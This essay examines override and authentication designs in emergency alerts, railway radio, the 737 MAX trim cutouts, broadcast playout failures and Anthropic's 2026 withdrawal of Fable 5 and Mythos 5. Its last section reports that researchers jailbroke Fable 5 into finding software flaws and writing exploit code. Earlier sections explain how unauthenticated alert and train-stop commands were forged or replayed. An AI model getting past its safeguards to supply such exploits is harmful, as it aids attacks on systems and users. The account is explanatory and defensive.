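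Cancelling a warning calls for care because a mistaken "all clear" during a real attack would bring people out of shelter. Restarting an escalator carries a similar risk, since someone may still be caught in it, so operators usually leave the restart to staff even though anybody can press stop. In Hawaii, however, Pacific Command had supplied the necessary evidence by 8:10, and the later steps did not make the correction more reliable.

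A better rule would let any officer on duty send a prepared correction as soon as Pacific Command confirms that there is no launch. The FCC went some way towards this by recommending written procedures for false alerts and for corrections over the same systems that carried the mistake. ABC7 reported that Hawaii also installed a new computer that can retract a false alert quickly. Radio Caroline also had no such procedure for correcting its false royal announcement, as far as Ofcom's account shows.

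The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported the FCC's main finding, that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay, but each required different safeguards. A second approver would have stopped the alert. Once it had gone out, the agency needed a prepared message and someone with clear authority to send it.

### An outside authority

Giving an outside authority the override makes sense when the people running a system can't see a danger or have a reason to ignore it. A radio station's playout computer has no information about a gas leak across town, and a factory owner may lose money by stopping production.

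These outside powers vary in strength. Perez points out that a US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the Secretary of Labor must ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court is impracticable. European law requires governments to prohibit a hazardous plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Requiring a court order protects owners from an inspector's mistake, but the delay may leave workers in danger.

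An authority can also have the right to act but no working way to do so. At about 1:37 a.m. on 18 January 2002, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed just outside Minot, North Dakota. Five tank cars burst and released about 146,700 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, which forms a cloud that burns the eyes and lungs. The National Transportation Safety Board counted one death and 333 injuries, 11 of them serious. About 11,600 people were in the area the cloud covered. They needed a warning to stay indoors with the windows shut, but most were probably asleep.

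The police knew about the gas but could not get a warning on the radio. Clear Channel owned all six commercial stations in Minot and relied heavily on automation overnight. One of them, KCJB, was the station designated to carry local emergency warnings. Police said they telephoned it and got no answer. Critics of media consolidation blamed Clear Channel for replacing local staff with computers.

Clear Channel disputed this. It said that someone was in its building that night, and that the police should have used the EAS instead of phoning, because the EAS could have interrupted the programme without anyone at the station answering a call. By this account, local authorities were at fault for not keeping their side of the system ready to use.

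Both accounts can be partly right. An automated station with a working receiver can broadcast a valid alert at any hour, so automation alone did not keep the warning off the air. But when the EAS route failed, the police fell back on the telephone, and automation had left few people to answer it. The link between the police and the transmitter ran through equipment on both sides, so a regular test from the police desk could have revealed a problem before the derailment, whichever side had caused it.

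### A proposal to divide authority by time

An organisation can combine these arrangements by letting a nearby operator act at once for a short period and requiring wider agreement for anything longer. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes this for automated electricity networks, building heating and traffic signals.

| Level | Who may act | Longest duration | Grounds |
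|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer on duty | 4 hours | An immediate risk to safety or to the system |
| 2 | Designated municipal controller | 72 hours | Unequal harm, poor accessibility or poor service beyond agreed limits |
| 3 | Civic board with community members | 30 days | Serious, persistent or systemic effects |

Any resident can request an override, but only the municipal controller or the board can grant one at the two higher levels. Each override switches the system to a fallback that engineers have tested, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a walk signal in every cycle. A board hold also requires a public notice and a plan to fix the problem.

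Software monitors the system and triggers an override when a measurement crosses a limit. The most distinctive measurement is a disparity ratio, which compares how much harm two groups suffer relative to their size or demand:

disparity = (harm to the group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

For a power shortage, harm is the electricity customers go without, and the baseline is what they would normally use. If older residents lose 12% of their supply while everyone else loses 10%, the ratio is 1.2, which is the limit Mushkani suggests. The other suggested limits are a predicted hazard rate of 0.0001 an hour, or a little under one a year, and 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day. Each city would set its own limits after public discussion.

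Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations, using only synthetic data. Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not as forecasts for any real city.

| Simulation | Measure | Without the override | With the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Heating in a community centre | Hours that older visitors spent in the cold | 2 | 0 |
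| Heating in a community centre | Energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic signals | Median wait for pedestrians | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Traffic signals | Mean delay for vehicles | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |

In the power simulation, the total shortage stayed at 76.51 megawatt-hours, so the override only changed who lost power. Customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 14.22 megawatt-hours instead of 49.72, while everyone else's loss rose from 26.78 to 62.29. That may well be fairer, since a power cut can be far more dangerous for someone who depends on medical equipment. The heating result is close to inevitable, because the original schedule turned the heating down at 20:00 although older visitors stayed until 22:00, and the override kept it on.

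The paper also claims a mathematical guarantee that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio below the limit at every moment, the ratio over the whole period will stay below it too. This holds if the two groups' demand stays in the same proportion throughout, but it can fail if they use power at different times. Suppose the fallback cuts everyone's supply by 10% in the afternoon and 50% in the evening, so the ratio is 1 in each period. If older residents demand 10 units in the afternoon and 90 in the evening, they lose 46 of their 100 units. If everyone else demands 90 and then 10, they lose 14 of 100. The ratio over the whole day is then about 3.3. A fallback that tracked each group's running total could avoid this.

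The simulations provide little evidence about who should hold the authority. They compare one control program with another and switch between them when a measurement crosses a limit. They do not model engineers who hesitate, boards that fail to meet, or people who request an override to speed up traffic on their own street. Mushkani acknowledges that real deployments would need protection against such strategic use.

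The time limits prevent an engineer's emergency decision from becoming permanent, but the proposal doesn't explain who may end an override early or whether an engineer may renew one. If a fault lasts five hours and the municipal controller can't be reached, the engineer needs to know before the fourth hour ends whether the automated system will take over again.

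## How a system checks that an override command is genuine

A command is well formed if it has the structure the receiver requires. It is authenticated if it also carries evidence of who sent it. An EAS header is only well formed, even when its three copies match, because anyone can copy the sender's name. A receiver that checks only the format will also act on a recording of a real alert, because the recording has the same sounds in the same order.

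### Code words in sealed envelopes

The Emergency Broadcast System, the EAS's Cold War predecessor, did authenticate its national messages. Its 1974 manual, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Emergency Broadcast System (1)* (1976), describes the procedure. Twice a year the FCC sent every broadcasting station a red envelope with two secret words for each day, one to activate the system and one to end the activation. On the President's order, one of two military centres would send a message by teletype, a typewriter operated over a wire, to the broadcast networks, the telephone company AT&T and the news agencies AP and UPI. The networks and agencies then relayed it to stations. According to the standing instructions in the library's *Emergency Broadcast System (5)*, the message gave the day's word twice. Staff checked the word against the list in the envelope.

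Because the code words changed daily, a forger could not reuse yesterday's message. Ending an activation required a separate word, so someone who had received the alert couldn't cancel it by repeating its code word. Tests had their own words on the outside of the envelope, so staff could check a test without seeing the real list.

The military centre also telephoned AP and UPI during the teletype transmission, and the agencies released the message only after this spoken confirmation. If the dedicated lines failed, the centre could use an ordinary telephone and a second list, kept in a white envelope. The caller gave a line number and a challenge word from the list, and the person who answered gave the matching reply, so each showed the other that they held the list.

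Every station had the same red list, so a single stolen envelope could expose up to six months of words. The day's word also did not depend on the rest of the message, so anyone who learned it could attach it to a different text for the rest of the day.

### A genuine code word sent by mistake

On Saturday 20 February 1971, an operator at the National Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, put in the wrong tape, as Erin Blakemore recounts on History.com. Stations received a real activation message instead of a test, with the real word for the day, "hatefulness". A member of the newsroom at Chicago's Channel 44 described for the Goethe-Institut opening the red envelope and finding that the word matched. The next steps were to broadcast a prepared announcement directing viewers to another station, WGN, and then to take Channel 44 off the air.

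The code word confirmed that the message came from the warning centre, but not that the operator had meant to send it or that there was an attack.

The code words then delayed the correction. According to the Daily Kos blog post *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack*, the centre's first cancellation contained no code word, so conscientious stations ignored it. At 9:59 Eastern time, 26 minutes after the alert, the centre tried again with "hatefulness", the word for starting an activation. It did not send "impish", the word for ending one, until 10:13. Blakemore counts six failed attempts in all. The stations that ignored them were right, since an enemy could have sent a false cancellation during a real attack. The warning centre was at fault because its staff could not find the word they needed.

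A few stations checked more than the code. WTIC in Connecticut verified that the alert was an error and did not switch to emergency programming, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. This was good judgement that day, but in a real attack the check would have delayed the warning.

The historian Steve Hoffbeck (2020) writes that investigators afterwards told the centre to keep the real tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter instead of beside the test tape. By 1974 the activation tape stopped automatically at the start so that a person could double-check it before sending. Both measures address the operator's mistake more directly than a stronger code word would have.

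### The recording that set off receivers in 2014

When the Emergency Alert System (EAS) replaced the Emergency Broadcast System in the 1990s, automatic receivers took over from staff who had checked alerts against a daily code word kept in an envelope. The new message headers had no equivalent of that code word.

On 24 October 2014, *The Bobby Bones Show*, a syndicated radio programme, played a recording of alert tones during a segment about a recent alert test. The tones came from a different test, the first nationwide one in November 2011, which had used the live presidential code. According to the FCC's *iHeartCommunications, Inc* (2015), an order settling its investigation, some receivers monitoring stations that carried the show treated the recording as a message from the President. They interrupted their own stations' programmes and retransmitted the codes, which set off more receivers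 in several states. Some television screens displayed text saying that the White House had requested the interruption, according to TV Technology's *EAS Community Buzzing Over False National Alert*.

Receivers had a "strict time" setting that could have rejected the recording by its date, but some stations did not use it. An EAS header gives the day of the year but not the year. The recording was from 9 November, day 313, and the show went out on day 297. A receiver that checked only whether an alert had expired may therefore have treated the recording as an unexpired alert from 16 days in the future.

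iHeart, the show's owner, admitted misusing the tones and paid a $1 million penalty. It agreed to turn on strict time in all its receivers and to make its best efforts to remove alert tones from its playback systems. FEMA advised other broadcasters to use the same setting where they could. Strict time catches most old recordings, but it cannot catch a forgery with the correct date. The incident also exposed a cost of testing with live codes, since a recording of the test could still set off equipment three years later.

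### The intrusions of 2025

In November 2025, intruders took control of equipment in the audio chains of two US stations and broadcast false alert tones and a song with racist lyrics. They did not need an alert receiver to accept a forged command.

On 23 November, intruders replaced the commentary on an American football game with their own audio on KFNC, a Houston sports station. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reports that a power cut had damaged equipment at KFNC's tower the day before, and that the station was broadcasting from a backup transmitter site. The intruders also reached WRIQ, a public radio station serving the Richmond area of Virginia. Radio World's *FCC Warns of Cybersecurity Risks After Texas, Virginia Breaches* reports that silence had triggered WRIQ's backup audio source, which the intruders had compromised.

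Both stations were using backup equipment when they broadcast the intruders' audio. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but staff rarely use backup equipment, so they may also neglect its passwords and updates.

Authenticating alerts would not have protected these listeners, because the intruders' audio did not have to pass through the alert receiver. It could protect other stations, whose receivers might otherwise pick up and repeat the false tones.

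### The FCC's security rules

The FCC responded with three requirements. The FCC (2026) published them on 31 July, and they took effect on 29 September.

Stations must replace default passwords before using equipment on air, and change any password they have reason to believe has been compromised. A password must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used for any other account. Stations may instead use another sign-in method that is sufficiently secure. They must install security updates promptly, though they may take time to test them first. They must also put the equipment behind a firewall, or on a separate network, so that only authorised people and devices can manage it remotely.

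The rules cover alert receivers, the link between studio and transmitter, and any remotely managed equipment that handles the programme. The cable industry's trade association had wanted to limit cybersecurity protections to the alert equipment. The 2025 intrusions support the broader scope, since an intruder who controls a later point in the signal path can broadcast false tones without compromising the receiver.

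The FCC had evidence that voluntary advice was not enough. It had urged stations to take similar steps in 2020, 2022 and 2025. REC Networks, which represents small stations, had found the password screens of 730 alert receivers exposed to the public internet. In the 2023 nationwide test, about 23% of alert equipment ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates.

The agency estimates the cost at no more than $26 million a year. It allows ten hours of a manager's time for each of 25,800 broadcasters, cable sites and satellite providers:

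25,800 × 10 hours × $65 × 1.07 × 1.46 ≈ $26.2 million

The last two factors account for wage inflation and employee benefits. The formula gives about $1,015 per organisation, but it includes only labour. A small station that has to buy a firewall and hire someone to configure it could pay much more in the first year, while a large company that already has both may pay almost nothing. The Massachusetts Broadcasters Association has warned that the safeguards may be complex and costly for some stations. Even so, they should cost far less than the full security plans the FCC proposed in 2022, which Native Public Media said would cost a station tens of thousands of dollars.

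When the FCC narrowed that proposal, it dropped a requirement to deal with end-of-life equipment. Stations must install the updates that manufacturers issue, but if a manufacturer stops issuing them, a station can comply while running equipment with a known flaw.

### Train stop commands

Railway radio commands have similar weaknesses. In Poland, a driver or signaller who sees danger can transmit a sequence of tones that makes nearby trains brake automatically. The trains' equipment responds to the tones without verifying the sender. On the night of 25 August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin, in the north-west. Polish media reported that the signals came with recordings of the Russian national anthem and a speech by Vladimir Putin. Services resumed within hours, and the track operator said passengers had not been in danger. Police arrested two Polish men after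 further incidents in eastern Poland.

In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about a radio link on freight trains. A device on the last wagon reports the brake pipe's air pressure to the locomotive. At the driver's command, it also applies the brakes from the rear, which is vital if a blockage stops the locomotive's brake signal partway along the train. The link detects radio errors with a checksum, a number calculated from the message. Anyone who knows the message format can calculate a correct checksum, so it doesn't prove who sent the command. CISA warned that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail, but it knew of no attacks using the flaw. The railway industry is developing replacement equipment.

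Designers had reasons to leave such commands unauthenticated. A driver who sees a fallen tree may not know which trains are approaching or which companies operate them, so the stop signal has to work on all of them. Secret keys would have to reach every operator's radios, and one missing key could leave a train running towards the tree. Many of these systems date from a time when cryptography was expensive, radio links were slow and few outsiders owned a suitable transmitter. Most importantly, designers considered a stopped train safe, so they saw a false stop as much less serious than a missed one.

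The same reasoning justifies an escalator stop button that anyone can press, but a prankster has to stand beside the escalator to press it, and each press stops only one machine. A radio command can be sent repeatedly from a distance and can affect many trains. The expected number of needless stops therefore depends on how determined an attacker is, and past pranks and mistakes give little guidance. A sudden stop can also be dangerous, because hard braking can derail a long freight train.

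### What a digital signature adds

A digital signature ties the sender's identity to the content of a message. The sender's software reduces the message to a short value, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one digit. It then encrypts the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the sender holds. The receiver decrypts the hash with the matching public key, calculates the hash of the message it received and compares the two. If they match, the holder of the private key signed the message and nobody has changed it since.

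A public key doesn't have to be secret, unlike the words in the red envelopes, because someone who steals a station's copy can use it to check messages but not to sign them.

A signature alone does not prevent replay, because a recording of a signed message includes the valid signature. The signed part must therefore contain the full date and time and a unique identifier, and the receiver must store the identifiers it has accepted.

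| Check | Stops a newly forged message | Stops an altered message | Stops an old recording | Stops a genuine sender's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching header copies | No | No | No | No |
| Strict time | Only if the date is wrong | Only if the date is wrong | Usually | No |
| Daily code word | Yes, until the forger learns the word | No | Yes, from the next day | No |
| Signature alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
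| Signature with full date and identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These results depend on the private key staying secret and the signature covering the whole message. If it covers only an EAS header, a forger could keep the signed header and replace the spoken warning.

FEMA signs every alert it distributes over the internet. Since 2018, stations have had to reject internet alerts with an invalid signature, but they may broadcast unsigned ones. A forger can therefore avoid the check by leaving the signature off. The FCC permitted unsigned alerts because many state and local authorities couldn't yet sign theirs. More than 2,000 authorities now use FEMA's system, which requires signatures. In June 2026, the FCC proposed that stations also reject unsigned internet alerts.

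The proposal leaves the over-the-air route open. The 2014 recording spread by that route, so rejecting unsigned internet alerts would not have stopped it. The FCC has asked whether to sign over-the-air alerts too, but they travel as sound, which carries data slowly. An advisory council calculated in 2018 that a typical signature, sent twice, would add 8.6 seconds at each station. Three stations would add about 26 seconds, which is modest compared with the roughly four minutes they already add to a one-minute message, though the extra delay would matter more for a tornado than for a slowly rising river.

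Managing the keys would be harder. Sage says every station and alerting authority would need its own signature, because stations relay each other's alerts. Each station also replaces the previous sender's identification with its own, which would invalidate a signature covering the whole header. If the signature left out that field, stations might be able to pass on the original signature unchanged. Only the authorities that originate alerts would then need private keys, but a forger could alter the station name without detection. The FCC has instead suggested reducing the number of keys by letting only certain organisations in each state sign.

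### When the check blocks a real warning

A receiver needs a digital certificate, which contains a public key and states who owns the key and how long it is valid. Certificates for alerts typically last a year. A receiver with an expired certificate and no replacement will reject genuine alerts.

A disaster can cause this problem by cutting off the internet when a new certificate is due. Suppose a station loses its connection for three weeks and each organisation it monitors renews its certificate once a year, on an unrelated date. The chance that a given organisation renews during the outage is 21/365, or about 6%. With four organisations, the chance that at least one does is about 21%. If one does, the station would reject alerts signed with the new key.

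A wrong clock can also make a receiver reject a genuine command. A receiver whose clock is a year slow may treat a new certificate as not yet valid, and one whose clock is ten minutes fast may reject a current alert as old. A power cut can cause such an error if the clock's backup battery is dead.

In the 2023 nationwide test, only 23 of 20,682 participants, about one in 900, reported a problem with the alert's signature. This is encouraging for ordinary conditions, but the test was scheduled, and no disaster had cut off stations across a region. The alert also came from FEMA, whose certificate every receiver needs anyway. Authenticating alerts from hundreds of counties, or from other stations, would create many more chances for a certificate to be missing.

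### Keeping a strict check from becoming an obstacle

Publishing certificates earlier would solve much of the certificate problem. If an authority published each new certificate 60 days before first using it, a receiver could store it in advance and keep verifying commands through an outage of several weeks. Longer-lasting certificates would also help, but anyone who stole a private key could then use it for longer, unless receivers learned that the authority had cancelled the certificate, which normally requires a connection too.

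A receiver could accept alerts dated within 15 minutes of its own time, which would allow for a modest clock error and still reject recordings from other days. It would have to store the identifiers of accepted alerts until the alerts fell outside that window, or it might act on a recording from ten minutes ago. Setting the clock by satellite as well as over the internet makes an error less likely.

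The receiver should also distinguish an invalid signature from one it can't check. If the signature doesn't match the message, the message has been altered or forged, so it makes sense to reject it. If the certificate is missing or out of date, the alert may well be genuine. An attended station could sound an alarm and let an operator telephone the sender, using prearranged words like those in the white envelopes. Paper lists need no internet connection, but staff must be able to find them, as the warning centre learned in 1971. An unattended station could wait for the same warning from an independent source, although any two-source rule raises the risk of missing a warning.

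When a system cannot confirm a command, how strict it should be depends on what the command does. A train might reasonably obey an unverified stop command but require authentication before moving again. Attackers could still cause delays, so the railway would need to trace transmissions and know where a sudden stop is dangerous. The choice is harder for a public warning. An unverified flood alert for one county might justify a brief interruption that tells listeners to check with local officials. An unverified message announcing a nuclear attack could cause panic across a continent if it is false, but a real attack may leave no time to check.

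## When an override cuts more than the fault

An authorised command that passes every check can still do harm if the switch it operates also turns off functions that were working. Engineers can give each function its own switch, or they can put several functions on one switch, power supply or list of users. Sharing is cheaper and leaves operators less to learn, but anyone who cuts off the faulty function also cuts off every other function on the same switch, supply or list.

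A table of what each switch removes can show, before an emergency, where an override would cut more than the fault. The table below covers an aircraft, a broadcasting centre and an AI service. It includes some events that aren't ordinary switches, because they remove things too.

| Switch or event | Intended target | What else it removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 NG, AUTOPILOT trim cutout switch | Automatic trim | None of the pilots' own trim controls | Pilots' electric trim and the hand wheel |
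| Boeing 737 MAX, either trim cutout switch | Runaway trim from any source | Pilots' electric trim and the autopilot | The hand wheel |
| Gas release at Red Bee Media | A fire | Playout and subtitle preparation for several channels | Channels with playout elsewhere |
| Channel 4's move to its standby site | Damaged playout | Subtitles, audio description and signing | Picture and sound |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access by foreign nationals | Access by Americans | Anthropic's other models |

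### The 737's trim cutout switches

An airliner's stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at the tail. Tilting it raises or lowers the nose, and pilots adjust, or trim, it so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. On the 737 they normally use thumb switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor. The motor turns a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that moves the stabiliser. The autopilot uses the same motor. Pilots can also turn the jackscrew by hand, using a wheel with a fold-out handle beside each seat.

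The 737 has two cutout switches between the pilots to stop the trim motor if a fault makes it run when it shouldn't. On the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, the switches are labelled MAIN ELECT and AUTOPILOT, according to a cockpit comparison by the website AviationHunt. The aviation blog Satcom Guru (2018) explains that pilots could cut off runaway autopilot trim and keep their own electric trim. Accounts differ on whether the MAIN ELECT switch removed only the pilots' electric trim or the automatic commands as well.

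The 737 MAX has two switches for cutting off electric trim, labelled PRI (primary) and B/U (backup), and either one cuts off all of it. They are wired in series in the circuit that operates the trim motor's relay, so opening either switch breaks the circuit. Pilots therefore can't cut off automatic trim commands without also disabling their own thumb switches for trim. Moving either cutoff switch also disengages the autopilot, according to an airline's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*.

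The MAX also had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that used the motor. It tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pulling back on a 737's column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but according to the manual it does not interrupt MCAS. Boeing almost had to design it this way, because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. However, pilots lost an instinctive way to stop one kind of runaway trim, so the less selective cutout switches became more important.

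Satcom Guru (2019) links the switch redesign partly to MCAS and argues that cutting only the automatic commands would have been better than trimming with the hand wheel. However, crews had no procedure for doing this. The runaway trim checklist required moving both switches on either model, so an NG crew following it would also have lost electric trim. Keeping the older layout on the MAX would have helped only if the checklist had included cutting the automatic commands alone.

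### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302, a 737 MAX, left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the left sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at an angle of 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. MCAS used only the left sensor. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing everyone.

Ethiopia's accident investigators, who published their final report in December 2022, reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders. In the table, a lower stabiliser figure means the stabiliser pushes the nose down harder.

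| Local time | Event | Stabiliser, in trim units |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40:00 | MCAS trims nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 08:40:12 | The pilots trim up briefly with the thumb switches | Up to 2.4 |
| 08:40:20 | MCAS trims down again | Down to 0.4 |
| 08:40:28 | The pilots trim up for longer | Up to 2.3 |
| 08:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cutout switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
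| 08:40:41 | MCAS sends another command, but the motor doesn't move | 2.3 |
| 08:41:54 | The first officer reports that manual trim isn't working | Drifting slowly down |
| 08:43:11 | The pilots make two brief inputs with the thumb switches | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 08:43:20 | MCAS trims down for about five seconds | Down to 1.0 |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they left the crew with only the hand wheel, which they couldn't use to move the stabiliser. The motor's response to the thumb switches at 08:43:11 shows that its power was back on. This gave the crew back the control they needed, but the same circuit also supplied MCAS. Nine seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the recording ended within half a minute.

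Satcom Guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019) suggests that the wheel may have failed because air loads on a stabiliser so far out of position put more force on the jackscrew than a pilot could overcome with the handle. Boeing once published a technique for this, in which pilots briefly release the column, turn the wheel while the load is lower, then pull back and repeat. Releasing the column lets the nose drop, which is hard to accept a few thousand feet above the ground.

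The Ethiopian report gave the most probable cause as repeated MCAS commands triggered by false sensor data, and described the MCAS activation as unrecoverable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States, agreed that MCAS was part of the cause. But in its published comments it argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time, and that the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. France's investigators made a similar criticism.

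After a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing told pilots that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before moving the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew moved the switches when the stabiliser was only halfway back to its original position. They also left the engines at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating and the trim wheel became harder to turn. The NTSB held that the airline had not prepared its pilots for this kind of failure, while the Ethiopian report placed more of the blame on Boeing's training and the lack of information about MCAS.

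The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report attributed the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, whereas the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Either event would have produced the same false commands, so the disagreement matters little to the question of the override's scope.

The figures make the NTSB's argument for trimming first persuasive. MCAS did not act while the pilots were using their thumb switches, and perhaps ten more seconds of trimming would have brought the stabiliser close to its original position. But the crew had to work this out while a stall warning shook the captain's column and the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds. Once they had moved the cutout switches too early, they could not finish trimming with the thumb switches without restoring power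 to MCAS. A separate cutout switch for the automatic commands would have made the order of the steps much less important.

Before the MAX returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required new software, revised crew procedures and changes to the trim wiring. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time they indicate a steep angle. A safety analysis on the FAA's website concludes that pilots can fly and land safely after any single failure in the trim system, without exceptional skill or strength. With these changes, pilots should need the cutout switches less often, but either switch still removes all electric trim.

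### Red Bee Media, 25 September 2021

Red Bee Media ran playout for several British broadcasters from its Broadcast Centre in west London. The building's fire-suppression system released nitrogen from high-pressure storage to lower the oxygen level wherever it detected a fire. According to Ofcom's *Broadcast Centre Incident Review* (2022), the system activated at 18:25 on a Saturday, and the escaping gas produced a shock wave of sound that damaged some servers beyond repair.

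Each broadcaster's losses depended on what it kept in the building. ITV's playout was elsewhere, so it suffered no disruption. The BBC switched almost at once to a second, staffed site. Channel 5 was off air for between 60 and 92 minutes, depending on how viewers received it. Channel 4's main channel returned for most viewers by 20:15, but its high-definition version was missing from Freeview, the free terrestrial service, until 23:35. E4+1, one of Channel 4's smaller channels, took nearly two weeks to return.

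The Welsh-language channel S4C ran its own playout in Wales, which was still working, but it shared delivery equipment further along the chain with the other broadcasters. When they moved to their standby sites, viewers in Wales lost S4C on Freeview for some hours.

Channel 4's standby site restored the picture and sound without any access services (subtitles, audio description for blind viewers and sign-language interpretation). The broadcaster had left audio description and signing out of the design in 2013 because it expected to use the site only for short periods. Leaving them out seems reasonable for an evening's use, but Channel 4 needed the site for nearly eight weeks.

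The loss of subtitles was unexpected, because Channel 4 had designed the standby site to carry them. According to Ofcom, the subtitle files weren't in the site's archive, and there was a fault between playout and the distribution network. Channel 4 had rehearsed with the site but never put the site's output through that network, so the rehearsals couldn't reveal the fault. Engineers took almost four weeks to identify it. Channel 4 told Ofcom that the engineers could test only at night, to avoid further interruptions.

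Subtitles returned to most platforms on 22 October. Viewers on Freesat, a free satellite service, did not get them back until Channel 4 moved its playout back to Red Bee in mid-November. The review gives 17 November for the full return of access services, while Ofcom's *Provision of subtitling* (2022), a ruling on Channel 4's licence, gives 19 November.

Channel 5's standby site matched its main one much more closely, and staff switched to it on air every three months. The standby site broadcast prepared subtitles from the start. On the fourth day the subtitles began to run short, because the system for sending new programmes to Red Bee and receiving finished subtitles had been in the damaged building and had no duplicate. A table of functions should therefore include how long each one can run without the systems that supply it.

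For a deaf viewer, losing subtitles can be much like losing the sound. Yet programme guides listed Channel 4's access services as normal until 14 October, and viewers learned almost nothing about the cause for the first 12 days. Programmes had returned within hours, which may have made the remaining loss seem less urgent to people who didn't depend on subtitles.

The legal quota was also a poor measure of the harm. Channel 4 had to subtitle at least 90% of its programmes over a year. A channel that normally subtitles everything could lose all its subtitles for 36 days and still comply. Channel 4 met the quota on most platforms despite four weeks without subtitles, and it also met its smaller annual quotas for audio description and signing.

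Freesat fell short of the quota at 85.41%. Channel 4 argued that the legal quota applied to the channel as a whole, and that its average across six platforms was 90.32%. Ofcom rejected this and found a breach, because averaging would let a broadcaster neglect viewers on one platform as long as it did well on the others. Channel 4 was right that the rules did not mention separate platforms, but its average would have hidden which viewers had lost the service.

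### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5. If a request concerned a subject such as cybersecurity, they could stop Fable 5 from answering and send the request to Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

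Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including the company's own employees. In practice, it required a government licence for each foreign user. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

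The stated reason for the restrictions was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that it cited laws on such use but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

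Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised security concerns with officials that week. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

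Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

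The government's stated concern was military intelligence users in a few countries, but its order covered every foreign national, including those of allied countries. Anthropic had no nationality check, so the cut extended to Americans as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed such checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A check could have kept more customers connected, but it would have required collecting identity documents from a very large number of people, and a foreign agency could still have used an American's account.

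Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason, saying that the same standard applied across the industry would halt almost every new release. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Export control specialists told Reuters that the rules might not apply, because customers use such models remotely and nothing is exported.

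Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little capability that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the test itself and had a strong interest in the result. The test also covered only the technique that Amazon reported, and officials could reasonably have worried about others that nobody had found yet.

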